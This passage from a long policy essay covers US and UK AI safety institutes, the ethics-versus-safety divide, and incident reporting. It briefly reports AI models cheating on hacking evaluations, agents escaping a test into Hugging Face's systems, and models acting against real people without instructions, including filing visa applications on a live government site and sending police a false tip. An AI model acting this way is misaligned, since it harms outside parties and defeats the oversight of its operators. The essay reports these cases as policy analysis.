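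CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, would fill in. By October the administration had renamed the agency again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science director and national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

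ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics feared that officials close to the president would soften or bury findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and it would be hard for anyone outside government to know without published evaluations.

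## What happened to British institutes when UK policy turned to frontier AI?

UK AI policy changed direction twice in two years. In 2023 the government, which had mostly left AI to existing regulators, began hiring people to test the most advanced models and promised to look for bias and discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. In 2025 it continued the testing but dropped the promise about bias. That February it also removed "safety" from its AI institute's name, four months before the US Commerce Department did the same with its own institute. Both changes in policy affected British institutes that had advised on AI for years.

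### Four institutes

The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to make data and AI work for people and society, and remains its main funder. The institute surveys public attitudes, studies technologies such as facial recognition and comments on draft laws. Most people in the field would place it in the ethics camp.

The government created the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and later added AI to its remit. It relies largely on public research money and works with many universities. Its projects have included weather prediction, health, defence and ethics guidance for civil servants, so neither "AI ethics" nor "AI safety" describes the whole institute.

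The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises officials on AI and biological threats. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes CLTR's mission, which is to "transform global resilience to extreme risks". CLTR's donors have included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. It publishes research on how to regulate frontier developers and trains people for careers in AI policy. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of GovAI. Both CLTR and GovAI are usually counted in the safety camp.

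These institutes were working across AI ethics and AI safety before the government took up frontier AI. In August 2023, CLTR and CETaS, a security centre at the Turing Institute, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for policymakers. The Turing's defence and security programme supported the research.

### The taskforce and the summit

In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. Ministers soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In September they announced that Britain would hold the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

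Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected within weeks, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They run BRAID, a publicly funded programme meant to bring together researchers on responsible AI. The taskforce's first progress report had asked for technical experts and leading technical organisations. Vallor and Luger accepted that the government needed such people, but argued that engineers working alone have a poor record on safety. Car designers who tested seatbelts on dummies shaped like an average man left women more likely to die in crashes. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, failed to ensure that their products worked on darker skin, and during the Covid pandemic the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels.

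They also asked who would settle the questions that testing can't answer. The summit's organisers wanted to stop bad actors causing "significant harm" and to keep advanced systems in line with "our values", but machine-learning specialists have no special authority on which harms are significant or whose values to use. This argument applies however likely catastrophe is, because even someone who expects AI to escape human control has to decide what the people controlling it should want.

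A few days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the organisers had concentrated on remote dangers, given a handful of large companies too much influence and left out the workers and communities already affected by AI. Someone could object to the guest list and still take the remote dangers seriously, but the letter's language suggested that many signatories doubted them.

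The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said AI posed significant risks. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that nine leading companies had agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The delegates also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Sunak turned the taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute.

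The testing agreement was voluntary, which soon became the Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint. The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's planned laws, included none on AI. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at Ada, said Britain risked falling behind the European Union and the United States, according to Research Live's *UK risking being ‘left behind’ on AI regulation without new laws* (2023).

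### What AISI first promised to test

The government's plan for the new institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), included several of the critics' demands. The department said the institute would build "sociotechnical infrastructure". In this field, "sociotechnical" work studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The four priorities for testing were AI help with crime and weapons, weak safeguards, loss of control, and societal impact. Under societal impact, the department listed privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. It said the societal impact work would build on existing British work, and named the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing Institute and BRAID, the programme run by Vallor and Luger.

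The plan also limited what AISI could do with its findings. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its staff could report that a model discriminated against some users, but they could not make the company fix it.

The taskforce had also recruited someone from the ethics camp. In October 2023 it announced that Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, would be a research director. She had left by 5 February 2024. Hogarth wrote that he and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could focus on her other projects.

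Her departure alone does not show that the safety camp had taken over. Hogarth's report also announced that David Krueger, a researcher known for his concern about extinction, was returning to academic work, and that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead research on societal impacts. Hogarth described the institute's first major project as the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier systems. Still, none of the three remaining research directors was known mainly for work on discrimination.

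How Hogarth measured recruitment probably mattered more than any one appointment. His core indicator was the staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. A sociologist who had spent twenty years studying automated welfare decisions would presumably not have raised that total. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer that May, had the kind of experience that counted towards it. She had helped found GovAI before working at OpenAI.

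Hogarth's February list of testing priorities was also narrower than the department's. Under societal impacts he mentioned how talking to AI systems affects people and what tasks people use them for, but not bias or discrimination. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reported that the committee had concluded the same month that the government was too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. This criticism resembled Vallor and Luger's, but the peers also worried about Britain losing ground to competitors, and wanted more attention to commercial opportunities along with near-term security and societal risks.

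### Ada's study of model evaluations

The Ada Lovelace Institute spent the first part of 2024 studying the evaluation of foundation models, the method on which AISI depended. For *Under the radar?* (2024), its researchers interviewed 16 experts between January and April and reviewed the literature. The experts came from companies that make the models, firms that test them, academic laboratories and civil-society organisations. A research programme at the culture department funded the project. According to the institute's *Evaluation of foundation models*, the public research funder UKRI supplied the initial hypotheses and asked for particular outputs, but the findings did not represent the department's views.

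The researchers concluded that evaluations were useful but could not establish that a model was safe, partly for technical reasons. Benchmarks let people compare models by their scores on a fixed set of questions, but if a developer has trained a model on those questions, a high score shows little more than that the model has memorised the answers. Red teaming is expensive and depends on the testers thinking of the right attacks. A result also applies only to the version tested. A customer who later fine-tunes the model, by training it further on their own data, can unintentionally undo its safety features.

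The companies' control over the process also caused problems. Developers could choose which evaluations to run, and outside testers without a relationship with a company struggled to get access. Interviewees said poor results did not always change a company's practices or its decision to release a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity, and that the people likely to be affected had little part in designing them.

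A laboratory test also can't cover everything that happens once people use a system. Suppose a model gives accurate medical answers in a test, and a clinic then offers it through a chat window to anxious patients who leave out half their symptoms. Whether that service is safe depends on the patients, the design of the chat window and the staff who read the results.

Ada's researchers still wanted governments to invest in evaluations by funding the underlying science, developing tests for the needs of specific regulators, and supporting independent testers through certification and guaranteed access to models. They thought evaluations were currently most useful for exploring risks, less useful for investigating a particular company, and least ready to serve as a mandatory test before sale. Even so, they wanted national regulators to have the power to block a release that appeared unsafe. Andrew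 Strait, another associate director at Ada, told Say (2024), in *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, that policymakers should be wary of basing decisions on evaluations alone.

Two of the institute's recommendations are in tension. It wanted test questions kept secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them, but it also wanted the public to participate more in designing tests. A regulator could involve the public in choosing which harms to test for while hiding the exact questions, but participants would then have to trust officials to turn their concerns into good tests.

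The study's sixteen interviews can identify problems, but they are weak evidence of how often companies ignored bad results. The study's warning that tests could be gamed has held up well. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. Ada had worried mainly about developers manipulating the tests, but by then models were manipulating them too.

The study shows that an institute associated with ethics could work on evaluations, the safety camp's main tool, without adopting that camp's priorities. Many safety researchers would accept most of its technical criticisms, and the government had already conceded in its 2023 plan that evaluations might miss what a model could do. Safety researchers would be more likely to disagree about the clinic, since testing whether a model can help with biological weapons can be valuable even if the test doesn't measure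 how patients fare.

### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications and matched what the public expected of such a body. These risks included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said his department was handling through other programmes.

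The three official descriptions of its work, set side by side, show how the remit changed:

| Subject | Founding plan, November 2023 | Hogarth, February 2024 | Kyle, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, under "autonomous systems" | Raised as a possible future risk |
| AI's influence on users and society | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
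| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Some early coverage overstated the change. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok. But Kyle's letter cited the *International AI Safety Report* on the danger that might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The change therefore kept the safety camp's central concern, in slightly vaguer language, but dropped one of the ethics camp's central concerns.

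Meyer also suggested that Britain was aligning itself with President Trump. That week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to discuss AI safety. The timing makes this explanation plausible. Free speech had not been a prominent part of AISI's work, so the mention of it makes more sense as a message to Washington than as a description of something the institute was giving up. But Kyle did not give this as a reason, and Hogarth insisted that the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

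In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. He also asked whether the government still had a plan to deal with these risks elsewhere.

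Kyle partly answered this in his letter by naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that systems are trustworthy. Neither is the same as having government scientists test a new frontier model for discrimination before its release. AISI had the staff for such tests and early access to models under an agreement with the companies. Kyle did not say that any other programme had both.

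Ada wanted the old remit back, but the AI Now Institute asked the government to take the word "security" more seriously than it might have intended. Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, did not mention bias in her statement. She welcomed signs that AISI, through its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, might investigate the use of frontier models in defence, but she feared that officials would examine these systems superficially and approve them too soon. She wanted evaluations like those engineers use for safety-critical equipment, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

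### Human influence and societal resilience

AISI's later research was broader than the letter implied. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for work on systemic safety, under a programme it had opened before the renaming. Over the next 18 months AISI published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how the phrasing of a question affects how much a model flatters the user, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It also set out an approach to societal resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with AI in practical use, and ran a pilot study of AI and workers' productivity with the government's new Future of Work Unit.

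In its largest study of persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An ethics researcher could have proposed the study because it concerns what products already on the market tell ordinary people, and a security official could have commissioned it because a hostile government might use the same methods before an election.

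That second reading may explain why research on influence survived while research on bias did not. A recruitment tool that discriminates can ruin someone's prospects without giving any foreign power an advantage. Testing whether a chatbot misleads voters fits easily within AISI's security remit, but testing whether it gives worse answers to voters who write in a dialect would come much closer to the subject Kyle had ruled out.

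It is hard to say how much research on bias the renaming stopped. No title or short summary on AISI's blog between February 2024 and October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination, even in the first year, when the institute still had its old name. The blog is an incomplete record, and Meyer noted that AISI had invited grant applications on how AI could reinforce bias in transport or emergency services. Still, this evidence suggests that the ethics camp lost a commitment the institute had only begun to act on.

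### Kyle and the Turing Institute

In July 2025 Kyle applied the same priorities to the Turing Institute. He wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, that defence and national security should be at the core of its work, and suggested that it needed leaders with experience in those areas. He also indicated that the government could review its long-term funding. Ministers had awarded the institute £100 million over five years the year before, and it had no other funding on that scale.

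The institute's managers had already been closing projects and cutting jobs to concentrate on health, the environment and defence, and many staff had lost confidence in them. In August some employees complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates British charities, and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September that she would step down.

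In this case, a government told an institute it funded what to study, and did so in writing. Critics of Coefficient Giving have struggled to show that it has told any grantee what to study. The Nuffield Foundation's money protected Ada from this kind of pressure, so Birtwistle could criticise the minister in public without putting most of his institute's budget at risk.

A defence focus also does not necessarily move an institute towards the safety camp. The Turing's security researchers had already worked with CLTR in 2023. In October 2025, AISI described a joint study with the Turing and Anthropic on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Khlaaf and her colleagues at AI Now had warned of the same weakness in military systems a year earlier.

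### The missing AI bill

Most of these institutes wanted something firmer than voluntary testing. In 2023 researchers at GovAI helped write a widely cited proposal to regulate frontier AI through safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences. When Labour confirmed in July 2024 that it would seek binding rules for the most powerful models, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed the plan and urged ministers to introduce a bill as soon as possible.

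Ada kept preparing for an AI law that had not arrived by May 2026. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for the bill, including who would decide what "safe AI" means (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025). Vallor and Luger had asked the same question in 2023, and Ada was now putting it to the people who would draft the definitions. The next month, Hersey's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* (2025) reported Ada's estimate that a draft could appear in April or May if consultation began in late October. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills on cybersecurity, facial recognition and digital identity but no separate AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). That month Ada's researchers were still warning that many governance arrangements relied on companies assessing themselves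 (Think Digital Partners, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, 2026).

CLTR worked on a more limited measure, a system for reporting AI incidents. Its 2024 proposal was broader than its reputation would suggest. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, CLTR feared the government would miss incidents such as bias in foundation models, failures in public services and harm from AI companions and therapists, as well as misuse. On CLTR's website, Shaffer Shane recommended that officials start with the most urgent gap and perhaps eventually collect reports from every British regulator. CLTR's September 2025 report was closer to its usual work and dealt with emergencies such as disrupted infrastructure and malicious attacks.

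Incident reporting had become urgent by the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked government systems in several countries and AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still resisted a general law. He told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating this, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued by the copyright owners.

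A few days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report near misses. It was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. CLTR had argued for incident reporting two years earlier, though that doesn't prove its paper persuaded anyone. A system built for cyber incidents would mostly not cover the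 biased models and harmful AI therapists on CLTR's 2024 list.

Narayan's statement also showed that AISI's position was fragile. He said officials had spent weeks negotiating with AI laboratories and the American government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of a legal right to such access, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to halt a deployment. Ada had recommended action on all three in 2024. The committee, made up of MPs from three parties, also proposed a framework of digital rights and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and argued that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. Birtwistle had made a similar argument when he objected to the loss of AISI's work on bias.

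A second committee concentrated on the harms that AISI had stopped covering. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without good reason. It found that AI developers were too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their products. Narayan had defended that division of responsibility when Baroness Chakrabarti questioned him. According to a UK Parliament transcript, he agreed that organisations deploying AI, including government departments, are accountable for discriminatory outputs. A local council that buys a biased system must therefore answer for it, even though it is less able than the developer or AISI to find the bias before it harms anyone.

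## Why might people who disagree about AI risk back the same policy?

In 2024, the think tank CLTR proposed a broad incident-reporting system. An ethics researcher could support it without accepting CLTR's view of which harms matter most. This would be an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a specific measure without sharing the reasons for it.

### Agreement in the courts

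The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea to explain how law works when people disagree about basic values. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of a law protecting endangered species. Some people may support it because they believe they have duties to nature itself, some because they want to keep ecosystems stable, and others because they hope an obscure species will yield a medicine.

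The US Sentencing Commission faced a harder case. Its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to crime rates. So the commission based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past, and gave specific reasons when it departed from them.

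People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires, as when they all favour racial equality but split over affirmative action. Legislators often create a regulator by agreeing that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving officials to decide what the words mean. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that agreements on abstract wording make constitutions possible, while agreements on particular practices let people live under them. He is more interested in agreements on particulars. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) says that when people in well-functioning legal systems disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

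Agreeing on specifics saves time, and the losing side gives up less. Losers in court "lose a decision, but not the world", as Sunstein puts it, because the judges have not rejected their deepest beliefs. But agreement on specifics can still produce a bad result. If earlier judges were prejudiced, a sentencing guideline based on their average sentence preserves the prejudice.

Judges have to decide the cases before them, and Sunstein thinks they should be wary of grand theories partly because courts lack a democratic mandate. Neither point applies to campaigners, who can argue from first principles and refuse any agreement. Sunstein also finds incompletely theorised agreements in politics, but anyone who recommends them to AI researchers has to explain why people who are free to refuse should cooperate.

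### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021) based their answer in *Bridging the Gap* on political influence. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time, and Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They feared that policymakers would treat quarrelling researchers as a set of interest groups, and that AI policy would become harder to change as positions hardened.

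They cited three precedents. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who were united against missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 ABM Treaty. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public dispute in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. These cases are weak evidence that unity brings influence, because they were picked to illustrate the point and the opponents of missile defence also had good contacts in government.

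Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorised agreement when nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and a shared practical problem needs attention now. Applied to an AI policy, the method would go roughly like this:

1. Each side looks for a measure that it wants for its own reasons. Both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse. One side fears abuse of vulnerable people, and the other fears the open development of dangerous future systems.
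2. They describe the measure in enough detail for an official to carry it out. A certification scheme with named tests would qualify, but a call for "responsible AI development" would not.
3. They defend it with modest reasons that both accept, such as the fact that regulators can't fix failures they never hear about.
4. They leave the larger dispute open, and neither side promises to support the other's next proposal.

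Stix and Maas thought people who disagree about AI risk could also back the same rules on military AI, disinformation and covert manipulation. Limits on manipulation, for example, might appeal both to someone worried about surveillance today and to someone worried that a future government could use AI to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas also describe how such agreements fail. Because the two sides never examined each other's reasons, they may not know when their support will end. For example, both could back tests before release, then split over a model that is dangerous but fair, or biased but otherwise harmless. Agreeing early can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. The worst outcome, in Stix and Maas's view, is agreement on a principle so broad that it produces no action and still discourages people from discussing their differences.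 They admit that the approach assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would dispute.

### Shared causes

Another argument for cooperation is that near-term and long-term harms come from the same sources. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for researchers to bridge the two sets of concerns. Bristow and colleagues list root causes that worry both camps, including competition between companies, weak accountability and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. If rushing to beat a rival leads a company to release both a biased product and an agent it can't control, reducing the pressure to rush should help with both.

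In this argument both sides have the same reasons for backing a policy, so it depends on the factual claim that the harms they worry about share causes. An incompletely theorised agreement does not need that claim. If biased hiring software turned out to come mainly from old personnel records, and loss of control mainly from the way developers train agents, the argument would be much weaker, but both sides could still want companies to report failures.

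In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) make the more limited claim that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A researcher could study today's systems and still be concerned with the distant future, for instance by asking whether unfair algorithms could make inequality permanent.

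Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the resulting confusion with an exchange about Nick Bostrom's warnings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Sorting out such misunderstandings can reveal either common ground or a real disagreement.

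### A common opponent

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, gave a more tactical reason. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, both of CSET, wrote that August that technology companies and investors were winning the argument in Washington while the people who wanted regulation attacked one another. Congress had seen dozens of AI bills, and most had gone nowhere. They proposed measures that each camp could support on its own terms:

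- more AI expertise in government, through better pay, faster hiring and properly funded agencies
- investment in the science of measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- third-party audits, perhaps with certification for some systems that federal agencies buy and a public body to oversee the auditors
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government money and powers to investigate
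- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management for high-stakes systems
- clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a self-described member of the safety community, makes the same case more bluntly. It points out that both camps supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, and argues that companies such as Meta benefit from the quarrel.

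This argument works only if both camps see the same opponent, and many ethics researchers don't. Deborah Raji objected that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction can help those companies attract investors and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. The industry is also less united than it looked in 2024. By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was asking for outside evaluators, so an alliance against industry would have to decide whether to accept his support.

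Arnold and Toner called the two sides "doomers" and "ethicists", for want of better terms. Bristow and colleagues think any binary labels make cooperation harder. "Near-term" can make people who work on bias sound short-sighted, although bias will not disappear soon, while "long-term" suggests that failures of control are far away. The more neatly people sort themselves into two groups, the fewer "surprising validators" (people who will publicly say the other side is right about something) remain. An incompletely theorised agreement needs such people, because a proposal defended only by members of one camp soon becomes associated with that camp.

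### What counts as an incident

Incident reporting is a good test of these arguments, because almost everyone who wants AI regulation supports it in some form. Police in several American cities have arrested innocent people after face-recognition software matched them to a suspect. Such an arrest counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the collaborative and the OECD, which runs a similar project, mostly gather cases from the media, so a wrongful arrest that no journalist hears about will probably be missing.

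The same arrest would not normally meet the definition in a law about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers critical harms from frontier models, which it defines partly by the computing power and money that went into training them. Training a face-recognition system costs far too little for it to qualify. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could both ask a legislator for "mandatory incident reporting" and then find that a bill with that title covers only one of their cases.

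In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Many safety researchers had feared this kind of event, yet California officials said it fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. The brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious ones.

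Other researchers want an even wider reporting system. According to Mitchell (2025), in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*, CSET's 2025 report on the mechanisms of AI harm called for mandatory reporting and comprehensive tracking. The academics Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticised New York's law for relying on compute thresholds, which don't account for how much freedom an agent has, what tools it can use or where people deploy it. They also wanted reports from organisations that deploy AI, since developers can't see what happens to open-weight models after release.

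An ethics researcher might welcome Matias and Zhang's attention to deployment, but the two were also trying to prevent catastrophes. One of their main examples was a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Disagreements about how much to report do not always divide ethics researchers from safety researchers.

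### Federal reporting in late 2026

The US government began working on its own definitions that year. In May, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants. One set of NIST slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished the continuing exchange of safety information from incident reporting, defined as formal notice to a government body. But the White House's testing framework for advanced models had no process for public incident reports, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Congress had not decided what an incident was or who should investigate one.

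In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must disclose and fix such incidents as a matter of national security, but its statement did not specify penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

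Within days, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA then published voluntary guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes it in detail. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. A near miss falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

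Applied to four cases, the definition gives quite different results from a test based on harm:

| Event | Effect outside the developer | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest someone after a false face-recognition match | An innocent person loses their liberty | No |
| A model under test files visa applications on a live website | No application processed | Probably |
| A model under test sends police a false tip | Police receive false information | Probably |
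| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent leak private data | People lose their privacy | No, because an attacker directed it |

The false tip is a real case, and the one where the camps' interests are closest. An Anthropic model sent it to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A safety researcher who wants to know why the model acted without instructions could use the same report as an ethics researcher who wants to know whether police could have arrested someone because of the tip.

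### Competition for attention

Many ethics researchers object that cooperation ignores politicians' limited attention. Bristow and colleagues record their complaint that warnings about extinction "hijack" the conversation and draw money and regulators away from current harms, though some safety researchers deny there is an imbalance. The events of October partly support this complaint. Face-recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests for years without prompting a federal reporting requirement, but the task force announced one about a day after Anthropic told the State Department about visa applications that had harmed nobody.

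A joint bill reduces this competition in Congress, which then needs to find time for only one law, but the competition remains inside the agency that receives the reports. Suppose an office can investigate 100 cases a year and receives 900 reports of discrimination and 50 of agents exceeding their instructions. If it investigates cases in proportion to the reports, it investigates only about five of the agent cases. If it investigates every agent case first, half its capacity goes to 5% of the reports. Someone has to choose, so the original disagreement about which harms matter most becomes a disagreement about staffing. Bristow and colleagues suggest assigning different concerns to different teams, which would help if each team had a protected budget.

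### Who writes the definition

Another danger is that one side's agenda absorbs the other's. American incident reporting could leave out bias, as Britain's AI institute did. The October guidance directs reports to NIST and two security agencies, and in November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). If bias is left out, a civil-rights group that campaigned for "incident reporting" will have helped build a system that doesn't cover its own cases.

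NIST's report on the May workshop is broader, covering both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A false face match could count as a malfunction. But the report collects participants' views and plans for future work, so it does not oblige a police force or its software supplier to report anything.

Arnold and Toner had asked for a public system with powers to investigate, which was not what the task force was building. The Pentagon official designing the new process was not party to any agreement between the camps. Sunstein saw this problem in agreements on words like "feasible", because the people who supply the details may not share the aims of those who agreed on the words.

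Working out the details also reveals conflicts that are easy to miss in a general endorsement. For instance, a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does nothing about a company that takes two months to notice. Liability is harder to settle. Arnold and Toner listed both incident tracking and clear liability as common ground, but companies may report less if their reports can be used against them. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. In November the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a story on a software company's news page. A think-tank bulletin listed by Newsroom America describes the recommendations more narrowly, as concerning liability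 for cyberattacks.

A safety researcher might accept such protection if it helps people learn about a near miss before it becomes a disaster. But if someone spends a night in jail because of a false match, the report may be their best evidence against the company, and protection could make it useless. A law could protect companies that report near misses and still let injured people sue. Both camps might support that law, but it is much more specific than "incident reporting", and companies would have more reason to oppose it.

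## Do both sides want the same thing from AI audits?

Arnold and Toner listed third-party audits, alongside incident reporting, among the measures that both camps could support. By then, researchers from both camps had been running audits for years. The ethics camp's audits grew out of tests for bias in commercial face-analysis software, and the safety camp's grew out of tests for dangerous capabilities in language models. Both camps now want much the same for auditors, including access to companies' systems and independence from the companies, but they want to look for different things.

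### The face-analysis audits

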